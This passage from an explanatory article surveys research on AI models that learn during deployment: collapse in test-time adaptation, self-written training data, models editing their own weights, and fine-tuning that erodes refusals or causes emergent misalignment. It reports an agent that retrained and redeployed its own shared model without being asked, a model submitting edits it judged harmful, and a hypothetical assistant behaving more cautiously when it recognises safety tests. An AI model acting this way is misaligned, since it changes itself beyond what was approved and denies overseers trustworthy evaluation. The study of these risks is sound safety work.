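Here p_c is the probability the model gives to class c. A model that gives 60 percent to "dog" and 40 percent to "cat" has an entropy of about 0.67. If it gives 99 percent to either one, the entropy is about 0.06, whether or not the prediction is right. According to *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), a model can minimize this objective by predicting the same class for every image. Confident mistakes push the weights in that direction, the changed weights produce more such mistakes, and eventually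 the model uses only a few of its classes, which researchers call model collapse.

Collapse can take a long time to appear. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested ETA, a refinement of Tent that ignores uncertain and repetitive predictions. On an existing benchmark of distorted photographs, ETA scored 43.8 percent, compared with 18.0 percent for the frozen classifier, and showed no sign of collapse. The paper then introduced a benchmark ten times as long, with distortions that changed gradually. On the version about as difficult as the original benchmark, ETA fell to 1.1 percent, while the frozen classifier scored 17.3 percent. An update procedure can therefore pass a test much shorter than the intended period of use and still ruin the model later.

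To fix this, they restored the original weights every 1,000 steps and otherwise let the model adapt as before. The model then scored 38.9 percent on the long benchmark. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) reports the same pattern with a newer type of network on the hardest version of the benchmark. The frozen model scored 14.8 percent, ETA without resets 1.2 percent, and ETA with periodic resets 23.3 percent.

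A full reset also discards useful learning, as it did with the foggy photographs in Sun and colleagues' experiments. Lim and colleagues therefore reset the model only when its predictions become unusually concentrated on a few classes. They restore only the layers nearest the output, where the damage tends to begin, and use an importance penalty much like the one in EWC to recover valuable weights. In one experiment, the model went through the same four distortions twenty times. Between the first pass and the last, its accuracy rose from 35.7 to 43.0 percent with selective resets, but only from 35.6 to 35.8 percent with fixed resets.

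### Which deployed models learn live

There is no sign that any leading general-purpose model changes its weights during conversations. In its October 2026 announcement, Google Research described modern language models as largely static once deployed. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, from March 2026, describes the weights of frontier models as frozen after deployment. Claude's apparent memory of a user comes from a separate database of information from past chats.

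*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) notes that companies disclose little about how often they change the models they serve. The evidence is therefore incomplete, and a user who notices a difference from one week to the next usually can't tell whether they are talking to a new release.

Forgetting is one reason for the caution, and security is another. The software engineer Sean Goedecke points out that if models learned from everything they read, an attacker could plant text for many of them to absorb. The planted behaviour might appear only once one of those models had access to something valuable, such as a means of payment. Hostile text can affect a frozen model only while the text is in its context.

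Narrower products have gone further. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) reports that MVTec has added continual learning to its industrial vision software so that factories can adapt a model as production conditions change. Cursor's coding models get new weights more often than any other product described here, and the company is exploring versions for particular organizations. But each checkpoint is still frozen while programmers use it, and Cursor's engineers design the reward, tests and release process.

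## When the system itself starts the update

People or fixed scripts start nearly all the updates described so far, and people also choose the training data and the update rule. A model can take over some of this work. In the mildest case, it writes its own training data and a program does the rest. It can also work out changes to its own weights when asked. An agent may even decide, unasked, that its weights should change, which comes closest to what a ban on self-improvement is meant to prevent. There has been at least one experiment of each kind since 2025.

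### Writing its own training data

SEAL, the method that Google's "dreaming" stage builds on, has a language model write the text it will train on. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, call this text a "self-edit". Suppose a passage says that a bridge opened in 1932 and was then the longest in its country. Asked to list implications of the passage, the model might write that nobody crossed the bridge in 1931 and that every older bridge in the country is shorter. A program trains an adapter on these sentences, then asks the model about the bridge without showing it the passage. This is the inner loop:

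θ' = SFT(θ, SE)

SE is the self-edit, and SFT (supervised fine-tuning) stands for ordinary gradient steps on its text.

The outer loop teaches the model to write better self-edits, which serve as its training data. The model writes five self-edits for each passage, and the program tries each one on a separate copy of the weights. The self-edit whose copy improves most on questions about the passage gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0. The program then discards the copies, along with what they learned about particular passages, and fine-tunes the original model on the rewarded self-edits.

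Rewards go out of date here for the same reason as at Cursor. A self-edit that helped an earlier version of the model may not help the current one, so each round needs new attempts. One trial takes 30 to 45 seconds because the program has to fine-tune and test a whole model to get one score. A round of 50 passages needs 250 trials, which take two to three hours if run one after another.

After two rounds with Qwen2.5-7B, Zweiger and colleagues tested the model on SQuAD questions without the passages. The percentages of correct answers were:

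| Training text | One passage | 200 passages at once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and the model's own text, before the outer loop | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and text by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| The passage and the model's own text, after the outer loop (SEAL) | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the bare passage achieves almost nothing, but restating it in several ways helps a good deal, even before the model has learned to restate well. The outer loop adds 7.3 points when the model learns one passage, but only 2.8 when it learns 200 together. With one passage, training on SEAL's text works about as well as training on text from GPT-4.1, a much larger model. Further rounds brought diminishing returns. Zweiger and colleagues think the model quickly settles on a style that breaks a passage into simple facts, which would leave little more to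 gain.

SEAL can also choose the settings for test-time training. In a second experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model was given the demonstrations from an ARC puzzle and chose from a menu of options that Akyürek and colleagues had developed. The menu covered flips, rotations and resizing, as well as the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the tokens that count towards the loss. After the outer loop, 72.5 percent of the model's choices led to a correct answer, compared with 20 percent before it. However, the test used only eight puzzles with five attempts each, so the scores were 29 and 8 out of 40. Zweiger and colleagues had also picked puzzles that the best hand-made settings could solve. The model's ability to recover most of the performance of those settings is useful, but it doesn't show that the model can find better ones.

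Keeping the updates causes forgetting. When the model learned one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones declined gradually but did not collapse. SEAL includes nothing to prevent this, and its reward doesn't measure forgetting, because each trial tests only the passage the model has just learned. Zweiger and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for getting worse at earlier tasks.

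People still decide most of what happens in SEAL. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up study, notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that gathers new data or rewrites the software around the model. SEAL limits self-edits to training text and a few settings, which a fixed procedure uses to update the weights. The software around the model also determines when updates happen, and the reward depends on questions with known answers. The model being updated need not write its own training data, since another model could do so.

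Zweiger and colleagues suggest ways to relax some of these limits. The model could learn from text that comes without questions by writing its own test questions while it still has the passage in view. It would then help set the standard for judging its own progress, which is a larger step than choosing its training data. They also imagine a model that learns when to update, perhaps in the middle of reasoning about a problem.

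### Editing weights on request

A model can also change its weights without any training. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, a Python session in which it could read and replace its weights. The session blocked any code that computed gradients or ran an optimizer, so the model had to work out every change by reasoning. Qwen was editing itself, whereas in an earlier blog post other researchers had used a frontier model to edit two layers of a much smaller model that tended to repeat itself.

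A session starts with the model's graded answers to 256 practice math problems. The researchers tell the model that the weights are its own, ask it to get better at competition mathematics by changing them, and instruct it to submit nothing if no edit helps. In each turn it can run code on the weights, generate answers to practice problems, or read its hidden states, which are the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. It is limited to 200 code runs and 20 forward passes, where a forward pass means one request to run the model and can cover a hundred or more answers. The copy that does the reasoning keeps its original weights throughout, so a bad edit can't impair its reasoning.

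The model judges its edits mainly by paired tests, in which the original and the edited weights answer the same problems with the same random seeds. The result is the average difference

δ = (1/m) Σ d_i

where m is the number of problems and d_i is the share of answers to problem i that are correct with the edit, minus the share that are correct without it. Using the same seeds does not remove chance, because even two runs of identical weights can start alike and then diverge.

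The session includes a ready-made function for one kind of edit:

W' = W − αuuᵀW

W is a table of weights through which a layer writes its output. The vector u, which has length 1, is a direction in the hidden states, and α sets the strength of the edit. Multiplying by uuᵀ picks out the part of the output along u, and the edit subtracts α times that part. If the original output is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), the edited output is (2.85, 4) with α = 0.05. With α = 1 it is (0, 4), because the edit removes the whole part along u.

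In one early session, the model found that nearly all of its finished answers were correct and that it was losing marks on answers that ran out of tokens. It took the difference between its hidden states in finished and unfinished answers as u. Weakening this direction in late layers, where the difference was largest, mostly made the model worse. The model then tried layer 8, this time averaging over 20 answers of each kind, and removed 5 percent of the direction. This edit did better in all three paired tests, so the model submitted it. On 490 problems that no session had used, with eight answers to each, accuracy rose from 57.2 to 58.3 percent. The increase is statistically significant but small for a session of several hours.

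The larger gains came after Fan and colleagues added an outside check. Before the model submits an edit, a program tests it once on 256 practice problems that the session cannot read. The model sees the result and decides whether to submit or withdraw. In the first eight sessions of this kind, it submitted three edits:

- In session 1, it changed one setting in seven layers. Accuracy on the 490 unseen problems rose by 0.5 points, which could easily be chance.
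- In session 2, it used the formula above on layer 63 with α = 5, which raised accuracy by 4.0 points. An edit this strong reverses the direction and makes it four times as large, so (3, 4) would become (−12, 4).
- In session 8, it added 0.5 to the "time-step bias" of all 48 layers that use the delta-rule memory described earlier. Accuracy rose by 6.6 points. In the model's own account, the change makes the memory fade faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less often.

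The best edit is also the simplest, and an engineer could have found it by trying a few values of one setting. The formula explains the gains of 1.1 and 4.0 points but not the gain of 6.6 points.

### Better reasoning, or more finished answers?

The model had 16,384 tokens for each answer, and an answer that reached this limit before the model had finished reasoning counted as wrong. The percentages on the 490 problems were as follows, with the last column calculated from the other two:

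| Weights | Correct | Out of tokens | Correct among finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.2 | 33.6 | 86.1 |
| Edited in session 2 | 61.3 | 28.8 | 86.1 |
| Edited in session 8 | 63.8 | 26.1 | 86.3 |

The model's accuracy on the answers it finishes is almost the same after the edits as before, so nearly all of the gain comes from finishing more answers. In session 8, the share of unfinished answers fell by 7.5 points. If 86 percent of the newly finished answers were correct, that alone would add about 6.5 points to overall accuracy.

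The model's reasoning may still have improved slightly, because problems that use up the token limit are probably harder than average, and it finished more of them while still getting 86 percent right. But in some cases the original model had only failed to stop. On one problem, it repeated a single sentence 549 times until it reached the limit. Such loops made up 5.6 percent of all its answers, so removing all of them would not account for the whole 7.5 points. Some long answers without loops must also have finished sooner.

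Retesting both versions with twice as many tokens would help explain the difference between them. If the difference mostly disappeared, the edit would have taught the model to use fewer tokens without making it better at mathematics. An operator would still benefit, because shorter answers cost less. But a fixed token limit would then restrain the model less than it appears to, since a model that learns to use fewer tokens per problem can solve more problems within the same limit.

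### Smaller models, and a damaged copy

Fan and colleagues gave the same task to three smaller models from the same family. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit. About 90 percent of its code runs failed, and at one point its output described it as a text model with no weights it could edit. The 4-billion-parameter model edited its weights by adding random noise and making other guesses. In all 17 of its paired tests, it solved 40 to 50 percent of the problems with the original weights and none with the edited weights, yet it kept adding edits until it had changed 240 tables and lists of weights. It withdrew the edits only at the end.

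The 9-billion-parameter model had the worst outcome, with its accuracy on unseen problems falling from 47.5 percent to zero. It had tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests couldn't reveal any loss of accuracy. It concluded that the edits had made things worse or had no effect, but submitted them anyway. In these sessions, the model alone decided whether to submit, with no outside check.

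According to Fan and colleagues, a model's ability to rewrite itself emerges with scale. The pattern is clear in how the models used evidence, but the comparison covers one model family, with one complete session for each smaller model. The 27-billion-parameter model also withdrew its edit in the only session where it had the same token limit as the smaller models. It succeeded when its own tests were limited to 4,096 tokens, which let it run faster tests and more of them, but the smaller models were never given that limit.

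A second experiment gives stronger evidence that the largest model can find a fault in its weights. Fan and colleagues took a copy of the model and overwrote eight rows of one table with strong noise, and the copy then solved nothing. They told the undamaged model only that some values were corrupted. It compared the largest weight in each table it checked with that table's median weight. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged table and no higher than about 162 in any other. The model limited the extreme values in the damaged table, but it also wrongly concluded that the damage was widespread, so it did the same in 19 healthy tables.

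The copy's accuracy on unseen problems rose from zero to 33.0 percent, compared with 58.5 percent for the undamaged model. Although the session had used only text, accuracy across six sets of image problems also rose, from 7.3 to 70.2 percent, compared with 84.3 percent originally. When Fan and colleagues applied only the change to the damaged table, accuracy on the mathematics problems reached 55.0 percent. The model had found the damaged table, but its mistaken changes to the healthy ones lowered accuracy by 22 points.

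The fault was unusually conspicuous, since weaker noise in the same rows barely affected the model. An undamaged copy also did the reasoning, so the experiment shows that a model can repair a broken copy of itself but leaves open whether a broken model could repair itself.

### Whether the gains compound

The worry about self-improvement is mostly that it could compound, with each improvement making the next one easier or larger. Fan and colleagues describe each submitted edit as improving on the last, and the accuracy of the model in use rises over the eight sessions from 57.2 percent to 57.8, 61.3 and then 63.8.

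However, every session started from the original weights, so the edit from session 8 replaced the one from session 2 and did not build on it. Three unequal results in random order will rise from first to last one time in six. Nothing in the procedure made a rise more likely than that, because the check compares each new edit with the original weights, not with the edit already in use. The edit from session 2 gained 6.6 points in the check (by coincidence, the same figure as the best final result), and the edit from session 8 gained 2.5. An operator who kept whichever edit did best in the check would have rejected the edit from session 8, which was the better one. The check used the shorter limit of 4,096 tokens, which may be why it ranked them differently.

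In the other five sessions the model withdrew, three times because everything it tried had failed its own tests, and twice after the check showed that an edit gained only 0.2 points. This was sensible, and much better than what the 9-billion-parameter model did, but it meant that most rounds produced nothing, which would slow any compounding process. Two sessions under an earlier version of the procedure also produced no edit.

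This kind of improvement is also limited. If the model had finished every answer, and the previously unfinished ones had been correct as often as the others, accuracy would have been about 86 percent. Raising accuracy further would require better reasoning, which these edits have not clearly produced.

Testing whether gains compound would require letting the edited model run the next session on itself, which Fan and colleagues list as future work. The edited model would have to be better at editing, for example by finding useful changes in more of its sessions, and not just score higher in mathematics. Wen (2026) makes the same distinction in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* and argues that repeated optimization alone does not establish recursive improvement. According to Wen, systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later updates, but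 studies have not yet established that gains reliably accelerate.

SEAL comes closer than self-rewriting to this kind of improvement, even though people control more of the process. Its outer loop makes the model better at writing the data for later updates, but the benefit levels off after about two rounds instead of accelerating.

### Deciding unasked

Unlike Fan and colleagues' model, the agent in Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, was not told to change its weights. Irregular, an AI security company, set up a system with two instances of the same open model. One worked as a coding agent, and the other powered an application that the agent had to maintain. Both loaded their weights from the same checkpoint.

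The application translated plain requests into "kelp", a query language that Irregular had invented. For example, it had to turn a request to add a column containing each row's rating minus 1.09 into a short line of kelp code. Because the language was new, the model could not have learned it in training, and the application scored 0 percent on a set of held-out queries. Any later success would have to come from the agent's work.

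Irregular told the agent that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle those queries correctly. The instruction didn't mention training, weights or deployment. The agent had access to the application's code, tools for testing it, training software, the model's weights and the deployment system. It could have changed the surrounding software, perhaps by adding a description of kelp to the prompt. Instead, it identified the shared model as the source of the problem, fine-tuned it and deployed the new version. The application and every future instance of the agent then ran on the new weights.

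The agent used standard training tools, as a human engineer might have done, which was technically less adventurous than writing new weight values by hand. It was also right about the cause, since the model did not know the language. Unusually, a request to fix a program led to a permanent change in the agent's own model, which no person had decided to make.

Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to training tools and the weights, and less likely when Irregular gave them a clear way to fix the application itself. Capability also mattered, as capable models proposed fine-tuning even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it. Completing the update was, in Irregular's words, "less reliable". It involves preparing data, training the model, testing the result and replacing the model in service, and a mistake at any stage can stop it. The gap between proposing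 an update and completing one will probably shrink as agents get better at long software jobs.

The experiment shows that unrequested updates can happen, and under what conditions, but it gives little evidence of how common they are in ordinary use. Irregular chose a task that the model could not do from what it already knew, and gave the agent access to everything needed for retraining. A customer who uses a closed model over the internet has no weights for an agent to change. Irregular is concerned about organizations that run open models on their own computers and use one capable model for several purposes, which it says is increasingly common.

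Arbital's argument that more capability helps with almost any goal fits this case well. The agent had an ordinary goal that a more capable model could help it reach, so it didn't need to want power or a better version of itself. Salib's counterargument, that an AI would have reason to fear its improved successor, applies only if the agent recognizes the new model as a successor. A coding agent may treat the model as one more faulty component, especially when the bug report is about someone else's application.

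The job was also bounded in the everyday sense, since it was only to fix one application. But Irregular showed that an agent's update could remove a learned refusal, and that the new model could absorb sensitive information and repeat it later without the original source. Both changes affected every service and agent that used the shared model, including those with no connection to kelp.

An engineer may have good reasons to train a model and to deploy one, but Irregular argues that an agent with permission for each step can combine them into a lasting change that nobody separately approved. Withholding the training software would have blocked this repair, but not the kind of edit that Fan and colleagues' model wrote, which needs only code that can write to the weights and a way to test the result.

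## What updates do to safety behaviour and earlier test results

An update meant to teach one skill can change unrelated behaviour. In Irregular's experiment, for example, the update removed a learned refusal. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and avoid deceiving people, but later updates adjust the same weights that store this training. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, nothing separates "safety weights" from "capability weights".

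### How harmless practice can weaken a refusal

A toy model with two weights shows one way this can happen. Suppose the model gives each request a score

s = a + bh

where h is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, and the model complies whenever s is positive. With a = 1 and b = −3, a harmless request scores 1 and a harmful one scores −2, so the model refuses only the harmful one.

A developer who wants a more helpful model now trains it on harmless requests, with a target score of 4. Because h is 0 in every example, the gradient for b is always 0, and only a changes, from 1 to 4. A harmful request now scores 4 − 3 = 1, so the model complies with it. As with the straight line y = ax + b, nothing in the loss preserved results for inputs it didn't cover. If the developer had included harmful requests in the training data, with a target of −2, b would have fallen to −6 and the model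 would still refuse them.

Real models use the same weights for many kinds of prompt, although they have no single weight for harm. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared models' internal activity before and after narrow fine-tuning. The changes on the training prompts were moderately to highly similar to those on separate evaluation prompts.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) measured how fine-tuning affects refusals. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat for one pass through public collections of ordinary instructions with helpful answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories that companies' usage policies prohibit, and GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. After training on a collection called Alpaca, the share of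 responses rated 5 rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama-2. Training on a second collection, Dolly, did somewhat less damage.

Qi and colleagues suggest two causes. The model may forget its safety training, or training it to be helpful may work against training it to be harmless, as in the toy example. Refusals of requests involving malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others, in both models and with every dataset. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage to safety, so the operator's training settings matter as well as the data.

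These models are long out of date, but the problem persists. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that models trained on harmless reasoning problems can use their reasoning to justify complying with harmful requests instead of refusing them.

### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

A model that refuses less often may still behave well when nobody asks for anything harmful. But in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning GPT-4o only on insecure code made it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for eradicating humanity. They called this effect emergent misalignment, and other researchers have since produced it with incorrect advice in several fields and with reinforcement learning. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026),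 training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent.

Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the model already contains something like a misaligned character, which the training strengthens. Another is that the model picks up the intent its training data implies, so code with hidden flaws teaches it to act like someone who would hide flaws. A third is that the effect comes from properties of the training process itself. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) says the evidence for each explanation comes from a different mix of models, data and training methods, so nobody can yet test one against another.

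Domingues and colleagues ran the broadest comparison so far, training rank-32 adapters for eight open models on thirteen datasets known to cause the effect. They tested each result on eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, and left out any test question from the same field as the training data. Their score for each behaviour is

Δ = (r' − r) / (1 − r)

Here r is how often the original model misbehaves and r' is how often the fine-tuned one does. A rise from 20 to 60 percent gives 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, so the model has moved halfway from its original rate to misbehaving every time.

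The average score was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Size doesn't explain these differences. Ministral also lost almost 7 percentage points on ordinary capability tests, so part of its score may reflect incompetence. The result for Qwen3.8 may come from its built-in recurrent memory, which the adapters did not change. This is a guess that nobody has tested by training the memory too.

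Domingues and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts from twelve of the datasets, but with good answers. These models hardly changed, so harmless training doesn't always cause damage. This seems to conflict with Qi and colleagues' finding that refusals weakened after training on harmless data. Differences in the models and training methods may explain the conflict, since Domingues and colleagues trained small adapters on newer models, whereas Qi and colleagues changed all of Llama-2's weights. The good answers may also have included caution that ordinary instruction data lacks.

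The usual test for emergent misalignment, a set of eight open-ended questions from the original study, can miss harmful changes that other tests detect. In this comparison, models trained on insecure code scored zero on it, averaged over the eight models, although their discrimination score had risen by 0.18. Models trained on one set of wrong mathematics answers also scored zero, although their deception score had risen by 0.31. An operator who reran only those eight questions after an update would have missed both increases.

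The effect also depends on details that seem unimportant. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) changed the format of the training prompts but kept their content, and the effect shrank by 52.5 percent on average. This makes it harder to predict which narrow updates will affect behaviour more broadly.

### Agents that train on their own tasks

In those experiments, researchers chose the bad data deliberately. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for unintended damage in systems that generate their own training tasks. They call such damage "misevolution".

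One of these systems, Absolute Zero, has a model invent coding problems and then solve them. A Python program checks the answers, and the model trains on the results. Shao and colleagues took four models that had gone through this process and compared them with the originals on two sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and SALAD-Bench. The percentages of safe responses were:

| Model | HarmBench, before | HarmBench, after | SALAD-Bench, before | SALAD-Bench, after |
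|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 7B | 64.0 | 59.5 | 75.4 | 69.2 |
| Base, 14B | 64.8 | 57.0 | 78.2 | 70.8 |
| Coder, 7B | 70.5 | 63.5 | 82.1 | 72.7 |
| Coder, 14B | 66.5 | 60.8 | 73.4 | 67.7 |

HarmBench has only 400 requests, so chance could explain some of the smaller drops. SALAD-Bench has more than 21,000, and every model got worse on it too. The two coding models showed even larger drops on requests to write malicious software. The smaller one's refusal rate fell from 31.3 to 0.6 percent after training, and the larger one's fell from 32.5 to 5.0 percent. When Shao and colleagues repeated the training for 200 steps and tested the 7-billion-parameter models every ten steps, safety declined gradually.

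These models weren't very safe to begin with. The two labelled "Base" had not gone through the usual training as assistants, so the experiment is weak evidence about a product with thorough safety training. The experiment also lacked a comparison with the same amount of training on tasks written by people, so we can't tell whether self-generated tasks are worse than any others.

A second system, SEAgent, operates a computer and trains on tasks that target its recent failures. Shao and colleagues tested it on tasks that would be unsafe to finish. It completed 39.5 percent of them before training and 55.3 percent after. For phishing websites, the figure rose from 18.2 to 71.4 percent. The original agent had avoided clicking on such sites and had refused some harmful instructions. The trained agent did neither. Rewarding an agent for finishing tasks does little to preserve its habit of stopping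 when a task is unsafe.

### Safety before and after test-time training

The training in those systems was long and its effects were permanent. There is less evidence about updates made during use. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Rashid and colleagues, 2026) tested TTRL, which treats a model's most common answer as correct, on five small models. It measured how often each model complied with a fixed set of harmful requests before and after TTRL.

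In one condition, the models trained only on competition mathematics. In the other, Khattar and colleagues added 50 harmless prompts of the kind people give a chatbot. The changes in harmful compliance, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Mathematics only | Mathematics and everyday prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | −3 | +11 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −1 | +3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −2 | +13 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −1 | +16 |
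| Llama 3 8B | 0 | +2 |

Training on mathematics alone did not make the models less safe. On two further sets of harmful requests, the changes were also mostly small, though one model became much safer. Adding everyday prompts made every model less safe. Khattar and colleagues think that TTRL strengthens whatever a model already tends to do with the prompts it receives. Because models nearly always comply with everyday prompts, they think training on these prompts strengthens compliance in general.

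The second condition ran for 350 steps instead of 250, which may explain some of the difference. The comparison is still useful for task-limited systems because it suggests that a model that trains only on the mathematics it is given may keep its refusals, while the same procedure weakens them in an assistant that handles mixed requests. The everyday prompts also reduced the gain in mathematics for all five models.

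TTRL accumulates its updates over many problems. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) studied updates that last for a single prompt. Models were given ten tries at each harmful request. Training on the plain text of the request raised the average share of requests that got at least one harmful answer from 4 to 17 percent, though the largest models were nearly unaffected. Resetting the weights afterwards doesn't prevent this, because the model has already given the harmful answer.

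### What a test certifies

Even an update that does no damage has to be tested before anyone can know that. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. An outside body tests a model M and writes a report, and the company then releases M. The report is useful because people use the same model that the testers examined. If the model keeps learning, users get M′, then M″, and the report no longer describes the model they are using.

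The Initiative illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot, which passes its tests and then learns from its users for six months. Some users are security researchers who discuss software vulnerabilities for good reasons, and CodeBot gets better at exploiting vulnerabilities without anyone intending it. Other users object when it refuses a request, usually because they have a legitimate need. If CodeBot learns from user satisfaction, it learns to give in to these objections, and the signal never corrects the mistake because the occasional user with bad intentions is satisfied too. CodeBot might also come to recognize the formal, systematic style of safety tests and behave more cautiously during them than at other times.

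These scenarios are hypothetical, but the first two rely only on mechanisms that researchers have already observed. The model learns what is in its data and shifts towards behaviour that is rewarded. GPT-4o became sycophantic in much the same way, even though OpenAI had trained and tested that version before releasing it.

Testing more often has problems of its own. Composer gets a new checkpoint about every five hours, which would come to almost 900 in six months if the cycle never paused. Automated tests can keep up with that, but outside experts who spend weeks probing one model cannot. A model that learns from everything it processes also learns from the tests, so it may get better at passing them without getting safer.

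Other practices depend on a fixed model. Published descriptions of a model's abilities go out of date as it updates. After an accident, investigators have to work out whether the original training or later updates caused it. It is also unclear when a constantly changing model becomes a new version that needs a new approval.

Systems that reset their weights after updating are easier to test, because testers can run the same update procedure from the same starting weights. Testers can't cover every possible input, but that is also true of frozen models. Persistent updates change the starting weights, so each round of testing covers only the updates made so far.

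### When safety training no longer comes last

Developers can currently make safety training one of the last changes to a model before release. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of a 2026 series on the forum LessWrong, calls this the last-mover advantage and argues that continual learning removes it, because an agent that learns on the job keeps changing after its safety training.

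The post treats deployment as an extra phase of training, with the aim of doing well at whatever work the agent has. Developers can choose their own training tasks and remove those that reward bad behaviour, but nobody selects an agent's daily work with that in mind. The post compares this with human jobs, where people who bill by the hour can become less honest about how they spend their time, and people in sales often get better at manipulating others.

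A second concern is that an agent may revise its own goals. An agent that is supposed to be helpful, harmless and honest will meet cases where these goals conflict, and might respond by ranking one above the others. A model without memory loses that conclusion when the conversation ends, but an agent that learns can keep it, and copies that share memories or weight updates could pass it on to one another. This concern is much more speculative, and the post acknowledges that other researchers disagree about whether agents would question their highest-level goals. The experiments by Shao and colleagues support only the first concern, that training for a job can weaken safety behaviour.

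Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data is also a weaker precaution when developers no longer make the final changes to a model's weights. An agent that keeps learning may pick up that material later.

The post argues that all these risks are much worse if updates are unbounded and illegible. An update is bounded if it can't take the model arbitrarily far from the tested checkpoint, and legible if people can read what the model learned. Both are matters of degree. A memory file in plain English is legible, and deleting it undoes its effect. The adapter for a single ARC puzzle is illegible, but a fixed script limits its training and discards the adapter afterward. A long series of updates to all of a model's weights is illegible and, unless somebody sets a limit, unbounded.

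Legibility helps people find problems but doesn't prevent them. Shao and colleagues also tested a coding agent that kept the same weights but wrote down strategies from its past work and read them later. Its refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 99.4 to 54.4 percent, a bigger drop than any in the weight-update experiments. Emergent misalignment doesn't require a weight update either. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that examples of bad financial advice in the prompt made about a third of a model's scored answers misaligned, compared with less than 1 percent when the same content appeared as documents.

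The authors expect companies to be reluctant to offer the public agents with unbounded, opaque updates, but worry that open models and competition could change that. They also report an argument by AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes that inventing entire new fields of knowledge would require continual weight updates. If Byrnes is right, the pressure for unbounded updates is strongest in open-ended research. A system that fills cauldrons, or fixes one program and stops, needs them much less.

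### Three replies and their evidence

The number of weights updated is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour will change, since a few weights can evidently do a lot if their effect is large enough. Researchers have produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter. For a table of weights with 4,096 rows and columns, such an adapter holds 8,192 numbers, about 0.05 percent as many as the table. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced this in a 14-billion-parameter model, using a large multiplier on the adapter's output. Other results support the view that a short-lived update to a few weights can't change much, including the mathematics results from Khattar and colleagues and the nearly unchanged control models in the comparison by Domingues and colleagues. That view remains untested for fast weights used to read long documents, because the experiments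 by Tandon, Feng and their colleagues measured prediction and recall, not refusals.

Another reply is that developers can repeat the safety training. The LessWrong post imagines a daily cycle in which an agent gets a small dose of training in good character before it returns to work. Several experiments have tried a single dose:

- Qi and colleagues mixed safety examples into the Alpaca data for GPT-3.5 Turbo. With 500 of them, the rate of harmful responses was 19.7 percent, compared with 31.8 percent without any and 5.5 percent before fine-tuning. Doubling the number to 1,000 didn't help further.
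- Shao and colleagues gave the smaller Absolute Zero base model safety training afterwards. Its safe responses on HarmBench rose from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, just short of the original 64.0. The remaining gap is only five requests out of 400.
- *Self-Jailbreaking* reports that as few as 50 examples of safe reasoning, mixed into the training data, brought harmful compliance down to a low level without hurting the model's reasoning. In about 37 percent of its safe responses, though, the model still began to talk itself into complying before it refused.
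- *HyperSafe* (2026) describes a method for restoring safety in models that somebody has already fine-tuned. Across 12 versions of Llama 3 8B, it cut the average rate of harmful responses to 0.1 percent or less on three sets of harmful requests.

Safety training can recover much of the lost safety behaviour, and sometimes nearly all of it, at least for refusals of openly harmful requests. Recovery is harder to judge for deception and bad advice. In the steering experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, researchers adjusted the misaligned model's internal activity to make it more honest. Its score on an honesty test rose to 79.4 percent, above the 56.3 percent it had scored before the harmful training. But 24.2 percent of its answers to the general questions were still misaligned, which the honesty test alone would have missed.

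Rao and colleagues came closest to testing a repeated cycle by training their model on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. In their first experiments, the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and the good advice seemed to work after only 40 examples and to protect the model from the second round of bad advice. Once they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the second round of bad advice could misalign the model again. They tested one model and used mostly one dataset, but the results are a reason not to assume that the effects of one round of safety training will last until the next.

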